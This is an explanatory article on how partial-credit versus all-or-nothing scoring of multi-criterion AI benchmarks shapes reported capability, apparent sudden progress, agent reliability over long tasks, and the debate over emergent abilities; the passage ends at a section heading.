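# Partial Credit, All-or-Nothing Scoring and the Measurement of AI Progress

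## How a task with several requirements is scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a marking scheme, that researchers use to compare AI models. Marking is simple when a task has one short correct answer, but many tasks now have several requirements. For example, a financial summary must include every relevant figure, leave out the irrelevant ones and use the right currency. A benchmark can give partial credit, awarding marks for each requirement an answer meets, or use all-or-nothing scoring, awarding marks only if the answer meets every requirement. The choice changes how capable a model looks and how fast successive models seem to improve. It also underlies a dispute over "emergent" abilities, which researchers have reported as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

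In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) present a benchmark of spreadsheet questions that they built at the data company Surge AI. One of its public tasks is small enough to mark by hand. The file is a clinical data dictionary, which lists the fields on a set of patient forms with their codes. The user wants the codes, with their values, that identify patients who have not left home for over four weeks or who have arthritis. A correct answer has eight codes for being housebound and two for arthritis. It should also mention that the baseline form has no arthritis field, which the user did not ask about but a colleague would point out.

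OpenAI's model GPT 6 Astra gave only three of the eight housebound codes and both arthritis fields, all with the right values. It listed no extraneous items, but it did not mention the gap in the baseline form.

A requirement that a grader judges separately is a *criterion*, and the list of criteria for a task, with any weights, is its *rubric*. The rubric here has seven criteria:

| | The answer should state | Kind | GPT 6 Astra |
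|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only correct housebound codes | exclusivity | met |
| 2 | all eight housebound codes | completeness | failed |
| 3 | the correct value for all housebound codes | completeness | failed |
| 4 | that the baseline form has no arthritis field | single fact | failed |
| 5 | only correct arthritis fields | exclusivity | met |
| 6 | all the arthritis fields | completeness | met |
| 7 | the arthritis value for both fields | single fact | met |

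Four criteria out of seven is 57%. Under the rule that GDP.xlsx uses for its leaderboard, the answer earns 0.

A completeness criterion requires an answer to include every item in a set, and an exclusivity criterion requires it to include nothing else. Information retrieval researchers would call these full recall and full precision. GPT 6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes and no wrong ones, so its recall was 3 out of 8 and its precision 3 out of 3. A rubric needs both kinds of criterion because either is easy to satisfy alone. An agent could include every code by copying out the whole dictionary, or avoid wrong codes by naming only the one it was sure of. The rubrics of 39 of the benchmark's 70 tasks contain both kinds. Other criteria forbid a specific error, such as giving amounts in pounds when the user needs dollars. An empty answer meets most of these but passes no task.

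### From seven verdicts to one score

If a rubric has *K* criteria and an answer meets *m* of them, a scoring rule is a function from *m* to a score between 0 and 1. The *strict score* is 1 if *m* = *K* and 0 otherwise. The *proportional score* is *m*/*K*.

A *threshold score* is 1 if the answer reaches a set cutoff and 0 otherwise. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether office agents obey a long company handbook, uses one as a secondary measure. Alongside the strict score, it reports the share of trials that fail at most one criterion, so the cutoff is *K* − 1. The cutoff could instead be half the criteria, in which case the data-dictionary answer would earn full marks.

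*Convex marking* gives partial credit, but less than the proportional share until the answer is complete. It is named for the shape of its graph against *m*, which lies below the straight line of proportional scoring and meets it at the end. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of tasks in a simulated software company, averages the proportional and strict scores in order to credit progress while keeping a large reward for finishing. On a seven-criterion rubric scored out of 100, the first six criteria met earn about 7 points each and the last earns about 57.

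| Rule | Score for *m* criteria met out of *K* | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 if *m* = *K*, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Threshold, one miss allowed | 1 if *m* ≥ *K* − 1, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold at half | 1 if *m* ≥ *K*/2, otherwise 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Convex | ½ × *m*/*K*, plus ½ if *m* = *K* | 21% | 29% | 43% | 100% |
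| Proportional | *m*/*K* | 43% | 57% | 86% | 100% |

Convex rules can be much harsher than this one. In the dental examinations described in *The Relation Between Students' Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics*, students got one point for a question with four to six true-or-false statements if they marked every statement correctly, half a point if they made one mistake, and nothing if they made more.

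So far every criterion has counted equally, as in GDP.xlsx, but many rubrics assign weights. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, scales the weights to sum to 1 within each task and adds up the weights of the criteria met to get the score. Suppose the data-dictionary rubric gave finding all eight housebound codes three times the weight of any other criterion. GPT 6 Astra's answer would then earn 4/9, or 44%. Its strict score would still be 0, because full marks require meeting every criterion that carries any weight.

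The proportional score also depends on how finely the author divides the requirements. Criteria 2 and 3 overlap because an answer that leaves out a code cannot state that code's value. The same five omissions therefore made GPT 6 Astra fail both criteria, although every value it gave was right. If the two were merged, the same answer would meet four criteria of six, or 67%. Merging them would not change the strict score, provided the merged criterion required everything the separate ones did. But the strict score depends heavily on which requirements are included. If an answer failed only criterion 4, because it did not mention one absence, including that criterion would lower its strict score from 100% to 0.

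In some benchmarks, an attempt can pass by meeting only part of the rubric. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents, passes an attempt that meets every criterion labelled "crux" or "critical", even if it fails less important ones. The benchmark also computes partial credit weighted by severity, but its leaderboard reports the pass rate.

A gate can combine the two approaches. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of work in PowerPoint, describes one from the earlier benchmark Mind2Web 2. An answer that fails any critical criterion scores zero, and an answer that passes them all scores the average of the other criteria. The data-dictionary answer would score 0 if the critical criterion were "all eight housebound codes". If it were "all the arthritis fields", the answer would pass the gate and score 50%, because it meets three of the other six criteria. *PPT-Eval* found that the gate often erased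 credit for real progress, and replaced it with a softer formula in which critical criteria still carry more weight than the others.

### Judging a criterion, scoring a task, averaging a benchmark

All these rules start from a grader's verdicts, and the form of those verdicts is a separate decision. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes "atomic" criteria, which take a yes or a no, from "analytic" ones, which a grader scores on a scale. A task with only yes-or-no criteria need not be scored all-or-nothing. GDP.xlsx has only yes-or-no criteria, and 4/7 is partial credit. If a grader instead scored criteria 2 and 3 by degree and gave each 3/8, for three codes out of eight, the proportional score would rise from 57% to 68%. The strict score, which requires full marks on every criterion, would stay at 0.

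Between the criterion and the task there can be another layer. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent gathers information from the web and turns it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint has several yes-or-no steps. The same verdicts on the steps feed four formulas:

- the strict score, which requires every step of every checkpoint
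- the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct
- the fraction of correct steps within each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints
- the fraction of all the task's steps that are correct

The second formula is all-or-nothing inside a checkpoint and proportional across checkpoints, so it fits neither label on its own.

A benchmark then combines its task scores into one number. GDP.xlsx gives each model five attempts at each task, takes the share of attempts that pass, and averages the shares over the 70 tasks. A task with 30 criteria therefore counts as much as a task with 3. Pooling all the criteria would give the longer task ten times the weight. The handling of attempts that hit a limit also affects the result. Garre and colleagues drop an attempt that reaches the one-hour limit, but grade an attempt that uses up its 200 turns as an empty answer.

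Averaging task scores loses information. A model that completes one of two tasks and returns nothing for the other has a mean proportional score of 50%, and so does a model that completes half of each. Under strict scoring, the first model scores 50% and the second scores 0%.

An index adds another round of averaging, across benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the firm combines nine benchmarks, in four equally weighted categories, into one score per model. One benchmark gives credit only when an answer meets the whole rubric, another gives zero to any code change that fails a "blocking" check, and a third ranks models by pairwise comparison. Because these scoring rules differ, a one-point gain on such an index can't be interpreted under any single rule.

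Professionals in 13 domains, from construction to healthcare, wrote the 70 requests in GDP.xlsx and the rubrics for them. The files are 58 Excel workbooks and 12 plain data tables, with 2.18 million filled cells in total. A judge model that can open the file applies the rubrics, which contain 791 criteria, about 11 per task. Garre and colleagues tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3% of attempts passing, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. No other configuration exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%.

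Those figures are low partly by design, because each author started from work that leading models had already failed at. They are also imprecise, because there are only 70 tasks. The choice of tasks alone gives Gemini 4 Argon's score a standard error of up to 5.8 points. Strict scoring also doesn't show whether the 62% of attempts that Gemini 4 Argon failed were mostly near misses or mostly far from passing.

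### Level, shape and ranking

A scoring rule most visibly affects how high a score is. On KNOWS, the best agent, Perplexity's Comet, scored 2.7% under the strict rule. It fully completed 35.4% of the checkpoints, and it scored 70.0% and 64.7% on the two looser measures. Human exam scores also vary with the scoring rule. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* reports that the average score per question for one set of student answers to true-or-false questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.96 across many marking schemes.

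For any answer, the strict score is never higher than the convex score, which is never higher than the proportional score. A threshold score can be higher than all three, as the table shows for an answer that meets six of seven criteria. The size of the gap depends on how the failures are spread. In TheAgentCompany, the best model of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had a convex score of 39.3%. Because the convex score is the midpoint of the strict and proportional scores, the proportional score for the same runs must have been 48.3%.

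The scoring rule can also change the shape of a trend. If four successive models meet four, five, six and then all seven criteria of the data-dictionary task, the proportional score rises by about 14 points each time, while the strict score stays at 0% for the first three models and jumps to 100% for the fourth.

Results on real models show the same pattern, though less extreme. Surge AI published both measures for GDP.pdf, a sister benchmark of 100 questions about PDF documents. Nova 2 Pro met 40% of criteria on average and Mistral Large 3 met 51%, yet both had a strict score of 2%. Near the top, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 73% and GPT-5.5 met 77%, and their strict scores were 17% and 25%. An 11-point gap in partial credit made no difference to strict scores at the bottom of the table, while a gap of less than four points at the top came with an eight-point gap in strict scores. These are different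 models measured together, so the comparison doesn't show progress over time. But if a series of models improved through the same range, their strict scores would stay flat at first and then rise.

The ranking of models is more robust, at least within a single task. No unweighted rule gives a lower score for meeting more criteria, so two answers to the same question can tie under one rule and differ under another, but their order cannot reverse. It can reverse when scores are averaged across tasks. For example, on two tasks with seven criteria each, model A might meet all seven on the first and one on the second, while model B meets six on both. Model A then leads 50% to 0% under the strict rule but trails 57% to 86% under the proportional rule.

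The top two models on GDP.pdf swap places between the two scores. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 25% to 23% on the strict score but trails it by 76.76% to 76.94% on criteria met. A difference of 0.18 points on 100 tasks is too small to support a conclusion. Panavas and colleagues found a larger reversal on HANDBOOK.md. Claude Opus 4.8, at its default setting, passed 18.9% of trials under the strict rule, against 21.5% for GPT-5.5. Allowing one failed criterion raised Opus to about 41% and GPT-5.5 to only about 32%. With 65 tasks, GPT-5.5's strict lead of 2.6 points could easily be chance. Opus's nine-point lead under the looser rule is harder to attribute to chance, and it arose because Opus failed exactly one criterion about twice as often as GPT-5.5 did.

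## How all-or-nothing scoring turns steady improvement into a sudden rise

A model's answers vary across tasks and attempts, so we describe its performance with the *per-criterion rate*, *p*, which is the probability that it meets a given criterion. Suppose that *p* is the same for every criterion and that the criteria are independent, meaning that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting the others. On a task with two criteria, the model meets the first in a share *p* of its attempts and the second in a share *p* of those, so it meets both with probability *p* × *p*. With *K* criteria, the expected strict score is *p*^*K*, while the expected proportional score is *p* for any *K*.

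The slope of *p*^*K* measures how fast the strict score rises as *p* increases. The strict score is a product of *K* equal factors, so raising one factor by a small amount adds that amount times the other *K* − 1 factors. A better model raises all *K* factors, which makes the slope *K* × *p*^(*K* − 1). The table shows this slope for ten criteria.

| Per-criterion rate (also the proportional score) | Strict score | Strict points gained per extra point of *p* |
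|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.1 |

As *p* goes from 80% to 99%, the proportional score gains 19 points and the strict score gains 80. If six models are released one after another, each ten points better than the last, from 50% to 100%, the proportional score climbs in a straight line. The strict score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and then 100%. Nearly two-thirds of the rise comes with the last model, which improved by the same ten points as the others. The strict score follows a smooth curve that stays near zero over most of the range of *p*, and it looks like a jump when only one or two models fall on the steep part.

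The steep rise comes later when tasks have more criteria. To reach a strict score of 50%, a model needs a per-criterion rate of 79% if tasks have three criteria, 93% if they have ten and 98% if they have thirty. The same series of models could therefore seem to improve suddenly early on one benchmark and late on another because the second has longer rubrics.

A cutoff on a single score can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the extreme case. In it, a model's underlying score on a task rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, but the benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a cutoff, so the result is 0 for every model up to some size and 1 for every larger model.

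Results from real models roughly match the multiplication. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from 2024 and early 2025 the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten added instructions, such as a required keyword or a length limit, that a program could check. As instructions were added, the share of answers that followed all of them fell steeply, while the share of individual instructions followed fell much less. Both measures ranked the models in the same order. The smaller decline means that adding criteria lowers *p* itself, so measuring *p* on one instruction at a time and raising it to the tenth power would overestimate how often a model follows all ten.

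*SWE-IF* (2025) reports the same pattern for code. Even the best models followed a single instruction less than 90% of the time, and most advanced models scored below 50% when they had to follow three or more at once. If the instructions were independent, a 90% success rate on each would give 73% on three, and a score below 50% on three would require a rate below about 79% on each.

### When failures cluster

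Independence is the weakest assumption in this derivation. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy for a model, with *p* = 1, and the other half are hard, with *p* = 0.5. Its proportional score is 75%. With ten criteria per task, it passes every easy task and almost no hard ones, so its strict score is about 50%. A model with *p* = 0.75 on every task would have the same proportional score but a strict score of about 6%.

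The difference arises because a strict score counts an answer as failed whether it misses one criterion or several. Missed criteria therefore lower the strict score less when they are concentrated in a few answers than when the same number are spread over many. Suppose there are ten criteria and answers meet 90% of them on average. If every failing answer misses all ten, the strict score is 90%. If the misses are independent, it is 35%. If every answer misses exactly one, it is zero.

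Some clustering comes from overlapping criteria, like the two that GPT 6 Astra failed because of the same missing codes. Clustering also comes from differences between tasks that an average hides. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed repeated runs of AI models on 228 software tasks from the research nonprofit METR. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. This result is about whole runs rather than criteria, but like the half-and-half example, it shows that a middling average can conceal tasks that a model nearly always solves and others that it nearly never does.

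This makes a per-criterion rate inferred from a strict score less reliable, and it changes the expected shape of progress. If failures always came together, the strict and proportional scores would be equal and neither would rise late. So *p*^*K* shows that steady improvement *can* produce a sudden rise, but how sharp the rise is on a given benchmark depends on how its failures are distributed. That distribution can also change between models. If a new model did perfectly on half the tasks where its predecessor was mediocre, and worse on the rest, the strict score could rise from 6% to 50% while the proportional score stayed the same.

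### What a test can resolve

The flat part of the strict curve looks even flatter on a benchmark because the number of tasks is limited. At *p* = 50% and ten independent criteria, a model passes about one attempt in a thousand. If it attempts each of 200 tasks once, it will pass none of them about 82% of the time. A model at *p* = 60% will still pass none about 30% of the time. Both models could easily score 0%, although the second would meet about 200 more of the test's 2,000 criteria.

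It is also hard to infer the per-criterion rate from a strict score of zero. If a model passes 0 of 200 tasks, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true pass rate is below about 1.5%. Under the same assumptions, its per-criterion rate could be anything up to 66%, so the model might meet almost none of the criteria or typically six or seven out of ten. The proportional score would distinguish these cases, because 2,000 independent verdicts near 50% have a standard error of only about one percentage point. Running each task several times makes the strict score more precise, but less so than adding tasks would, because runs on the same task often agree.

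Near the ceiling, it is the proportional score that flattens. Two models with per-criterion rates of 98% and 99% are one point apart on the proportional score, which most readers would call a tie, but their strict scores are 82% and 90%. Part of this advantage is only magnification, because the strict score enlarges the noise along with the difference. On 200 tasks with independent criteria, the gap between the models is about two and a half times its standard error on either score.

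The strict score has an advantage when two models distribute their failures differently. Suppose both meet 98% of criteria, but one misses criteria at random across tasks while the other fails every criterion on one task in fifty and meets all the others. Both have the same proportional score, but the first has a strict score of 82% and the second 98%.

### Choosing a scale

Equal steps on the proportional scale may not be equal improvements in ability, so the proportional score isn't clearly a truer measure than the strict one. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's failures, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten-elevenths of them. The strict score is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on the number of criteria. If all the criteria are equally hard and independent, both scales rank models in the same order, but that ranking doesn't determine how far apart the models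 are in ability.

A logarithmic scale removes the late rise. The logarithm of *p*^*K* is *K* × log *p*, so on this scale a ten-criterion curve is a one-criterion curve stretched tenfold. For the six models above, the step from 50% to 60% multiplies the strict score by six, while the step from 90% to 100% multiplies it by less than three. The models' scores therefore rise at an increasing rate on the strict scale, evenly on the proportional scale and at a decreasing rate on the log scale. However, a log scale gives the most space to the very low scores that a test of ordinary size cannot measure, and it cannot show a score of zero.

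The logit scale stretches both ends of the percentage range. The logit of *p* is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so the distance from 90% to 99% (2.4 units) is slightly greater than the distance from 50% to 90% (2.2 units). Near the ceiling, the number of criteria has little effect on the shape of the strict curve. When failures are rare and independent, a ten-criterion task fails about ten times as often as a single criterion, so the strict and proportional curves run almost parallel, about 2.3 units apart. The gap widens at low scores. At *p* = 50%, the proportional score has a logit of 0 and the strict score about −7.

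Statistical models of test results often use logits because logits put the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty on the same scale. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Treating equal distances on the scale as equal gains also depends on the assumed logistic curve, since a different curve with a suitably stretched scale would make the same predictions. Human time is a more familiar unit for measuring tasks, but equal ratios of time need not be equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

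### From criteria to steps

The same multiplication applies to a task done in sequence, if one wrong step spoils the result. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formal version. If each of *N* steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance of finishing correctly is (1 − ε)^*N*, which is at most e^(−ε*N*). With a 1% error rate, a model has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. (In the best-known argument about emergent abilities, the steps are tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time.)

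In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured task length in time instead of steps. In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an AI agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. The agent would then have a half-life *h* and succeed on a task of human length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

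We would expect a constant hazard if a task consisted of many subtasks and the agent had to succeed at all of them. Unlike the number of criteria in a rubric, the number of subtasks the task is divided into doesn't affect the chance of success. An hour's work has the same chance whether we count it as six ten-minute subtasks or sixty one-minute ones.

Under this model, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest that it completes half the time. For 99% reliability, the fraction is about a seventieth. If the half-life keeps doubling, an agent's chance of completing an eight-hour task should rise from 6% to 25%, 50% and then 71% as the half-life grows from two hours to four, eight and sixteen. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had estimated, this rise would take 21 months, which is fast but not sudden.

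Ord tested the constant-hazard model on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes and an 80% rate on tasks of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% rate at 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By eye, the exponential curve fitted the AI data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. It fitted the human data worse. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord noted that the difference could also arise because the human curve averages people of different abilities.

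Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted new fits with a Weibull curve, whose extra "shape" parameter lets the hazard rise or fall. A shape of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. The correction matters most at high reliability. With a shape of 0.6, the 99% task length is about 1/1,200 of the 50% length, compared with 1/70 under a constant hazard. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% length about twenty times higher, so Ord now regards such figures as deeply uncertain.

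The falling hazard may result from averaging across tasks that each have a constant hazard, if some are riskier per minute than others. Among long tasks, an agent would succeed mainly on the safer ones, so the overall success rate would fall more slowly than any single half-life would imply. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of METR's type, unless it is too steep, could come from tasks with constant hazards. It could also come from tasks whose hazards rise. These cases cannot be distinguished by plotting success rates against task length.

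Under some assumptions, repeated runs can show whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at each moment, changes during a task. If the hazard on each task is constant, two independent runs both succeed exactly as often as one run would on a task twice as long. This remains true after averaging over safe and risky tasks. A falling hazard would make joint success rarer than that, and a rising one would make it more common. In METR's data, Ruiqi Zhao found no model for which the 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the intervals indicated a rising one. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These comparisons treat a short task as the beginning of a longer one, which the data cannot confirm. A long task may be harder for an agent than its human time suggests.

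### Counting the steps directly

Experiments that control the number of steps avoid this problem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of knowledge from training, so any failure was in carrying out simple instructions repeatedly.

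"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" starts by solving the constant-error formula for task length. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a model has a 50% chance of making no mistake for about ln 2/(1 − *p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. For lengths of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps, the model needs step accuracies of 93.3%, 96.6%, 98.3%, 99.1% and 99.6%. The gain needed for each doubling shrinks from over three points to less than half a point. A short test would therefore show progress slowing down while the achievable length grew exponentially, which is the illusion in the title.

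In the experiment, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. This means its average accuracy per step can't have been much above 95%, despite its near-perfect first step.

Sinha and colleagues then let leading models reason and asked them to add up a long list in a single turn, to find the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though these are rough estimates from only 20 to 50 trials per model. If every step had the same independent chance of error, these lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. A per-step score would put the three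 models within a fifth of a percentage point of each other, although GPT-5 could handle lists eighteen times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

The experiment also showed that accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, so errors were not independent. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse as errors were added. Adding errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

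Errors can cluster because one mistake leads to others, and this affects the two scores differently. A run fails under strict scoring at the first mistake, so later mistakes don't change that score, but they do lower the share of correct steps. Estimating *p* from that share and raising it to the power of the number of steps would therefore give too low a forecast of flawless runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring the reliability of agents, also treats independence as a simplification, on the grounds that a confused agent tends to stay confused.

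In most real tasks, an agent can notice a mistake and undo it, which the running-sum experiment did not measure. Recovery makes long tasks easier than the formula implies, but a tendency to repeat mistakes makes recovery less likely. When Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, they judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved something like this tendency, though they noted that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that the assumption of independent errors is a useful baseline, not an established law. In the studies it reviews, runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

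## The argument that emergent abilities come from the choice of metric

In the early 2020s, researchers comparing language models of different sizes noticed that some scores stayed near zero, or near chance, up to a certain size and then rose steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these cases and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, adding that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden rises came from how researchers scored the models. The models in both papers are now several generations old, but researchers still cite the dispute when they discuss whether AI progress is predictable.

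### The claim and its first caveats

Much of the evidence came from BIG-Bench, a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size. On others they stayed near zero and then jumped, which the BIG-Bench researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour. One such task mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion.

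Results on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, also show why some researchers thought extrapolation would fail. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change to either.

The size at which an ability appeared also varied between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, even though larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

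The list of emergent abilities soon grew. Wei counted 67 from BIG-Bench alone in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. For 48 of them, the first model he listed as showing the ability was the largest in its family (GPT-3, LaMDA or PaLM). Only one score in that family was therefore clearly above chance, which isn't enough to tell a jump from a steep climb. The largest PaLM model was almost nine times the size of the next largest.

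Both research groups warned early on that the metric might matter. The BIG-Bench team found that the probability that models gave to correct answers could rise smoothly while accuracy jumped. Wei and colleagues warned that exact match, which gives credit only if the output is identical to the target, could make gradual improvement on long answers look like emergence. They said the same might apply to multi-step problems if researchers marked only the final answer. They also checked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks using cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. On all six, the loss fell even among small LaMDA models whose scores were no better than chance.

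However, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps in scores. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Three text-generation tasks still showed jumps under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for resembling a reference text. The loss improved before the score did, but it didn't predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

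### The argument, premise by premise

Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the probability of getting each token right rises steadily with model size. They based this on scaling laws, which describe how a model's average loss on text falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they set the loss per token to (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*), where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* and *c* are positive constants. The probability of getting a token right is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^(−*a*)). But scaling laws mostly describe averages over large amounts of text, and a smooth average doesn't guarantee that the loss falls smoothly on the tokens of one particular task.

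The next premise is that common metrics distort this smooth improvement. Exact match requires all *L* tokens of an answer to be right, just as strict scoring with *L* criteria requires all of them to be met. If errors are independent, the expected score is therefore exp(−*L* × (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*)).

In this formula, increasing *L* has the same effect as increasing *c*. On the logarithmic size axis of these graphs, the curve for a five-token answer therefore has the same shape as the curve for a one-token answer but lies further to the right. With *a* = 0.9, for example, a model must be six times as large to get the same score on the five-token answer. The longer answer seems to emerge more suddenly because its curve rises within the range of sizes that researchers tested, while the one-token curve has already levelled off.

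Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that token errors are not independent and that the error rate varies within an answer. One carrying mistake, for example, can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster this way, exact-match scores are higher than the formula implies for the same average error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues used the formula only to match the published curves qualitatively.

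Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice and there is nothing to multiply. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four successive models give the correct one probabilities of 40%, 48%, 52% and 60%. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the correct option's probability and 1, falls steadily from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16.

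This explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the questions cross the 50% line at different model sizes, the average grade will rise gradually. It will jump only if many questions cross at about the same size, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why they would.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a model with a very low success rate will often score zero on a test with few questions. If researchers also test only a few large models, a gradual rise can look like a flat line followed by a jump.

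### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as they got larger if the correct answer had four or five digits. When the same answers were scored by *token edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

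Because the answers were the same, the difference in shape must have come from the metric. But the experiment had only four model sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI did not offer access to the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues had located the jump in three-digit arithmetic. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, and neither metric can show what happened between them. The smooth curve shows that the largest model's gain was in proportion to the earlier gains, but performance could still have changed abruptly somewhere between those two sizes.

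It is also unclear how well edit distance measures arithmetic ability. Quanta Magazine illustrated the case for partial credit with 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Edit distance does not measure numerical closeness. If each digit is a token, 376 and 978 are both one edit away from the correct 378, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. If the correct answer is 4,000, 3,999 has every digit wrong and 9,000 has only one wrong.

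A model can also reduce its edit distance without being able to add. It might learn to give answers of the right length, or to get the last digit right, which requires adding only the units column. These could be steps towards addition, but a smooth curve doesn't show that they are.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping exact match as the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks. As the correct answer got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as the formula predicts. This is better evidence that small models had some of the ability than the edit-distance curve is, because exact match counts only completely correct answers.

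### Looking for jumps across BIG-Bench

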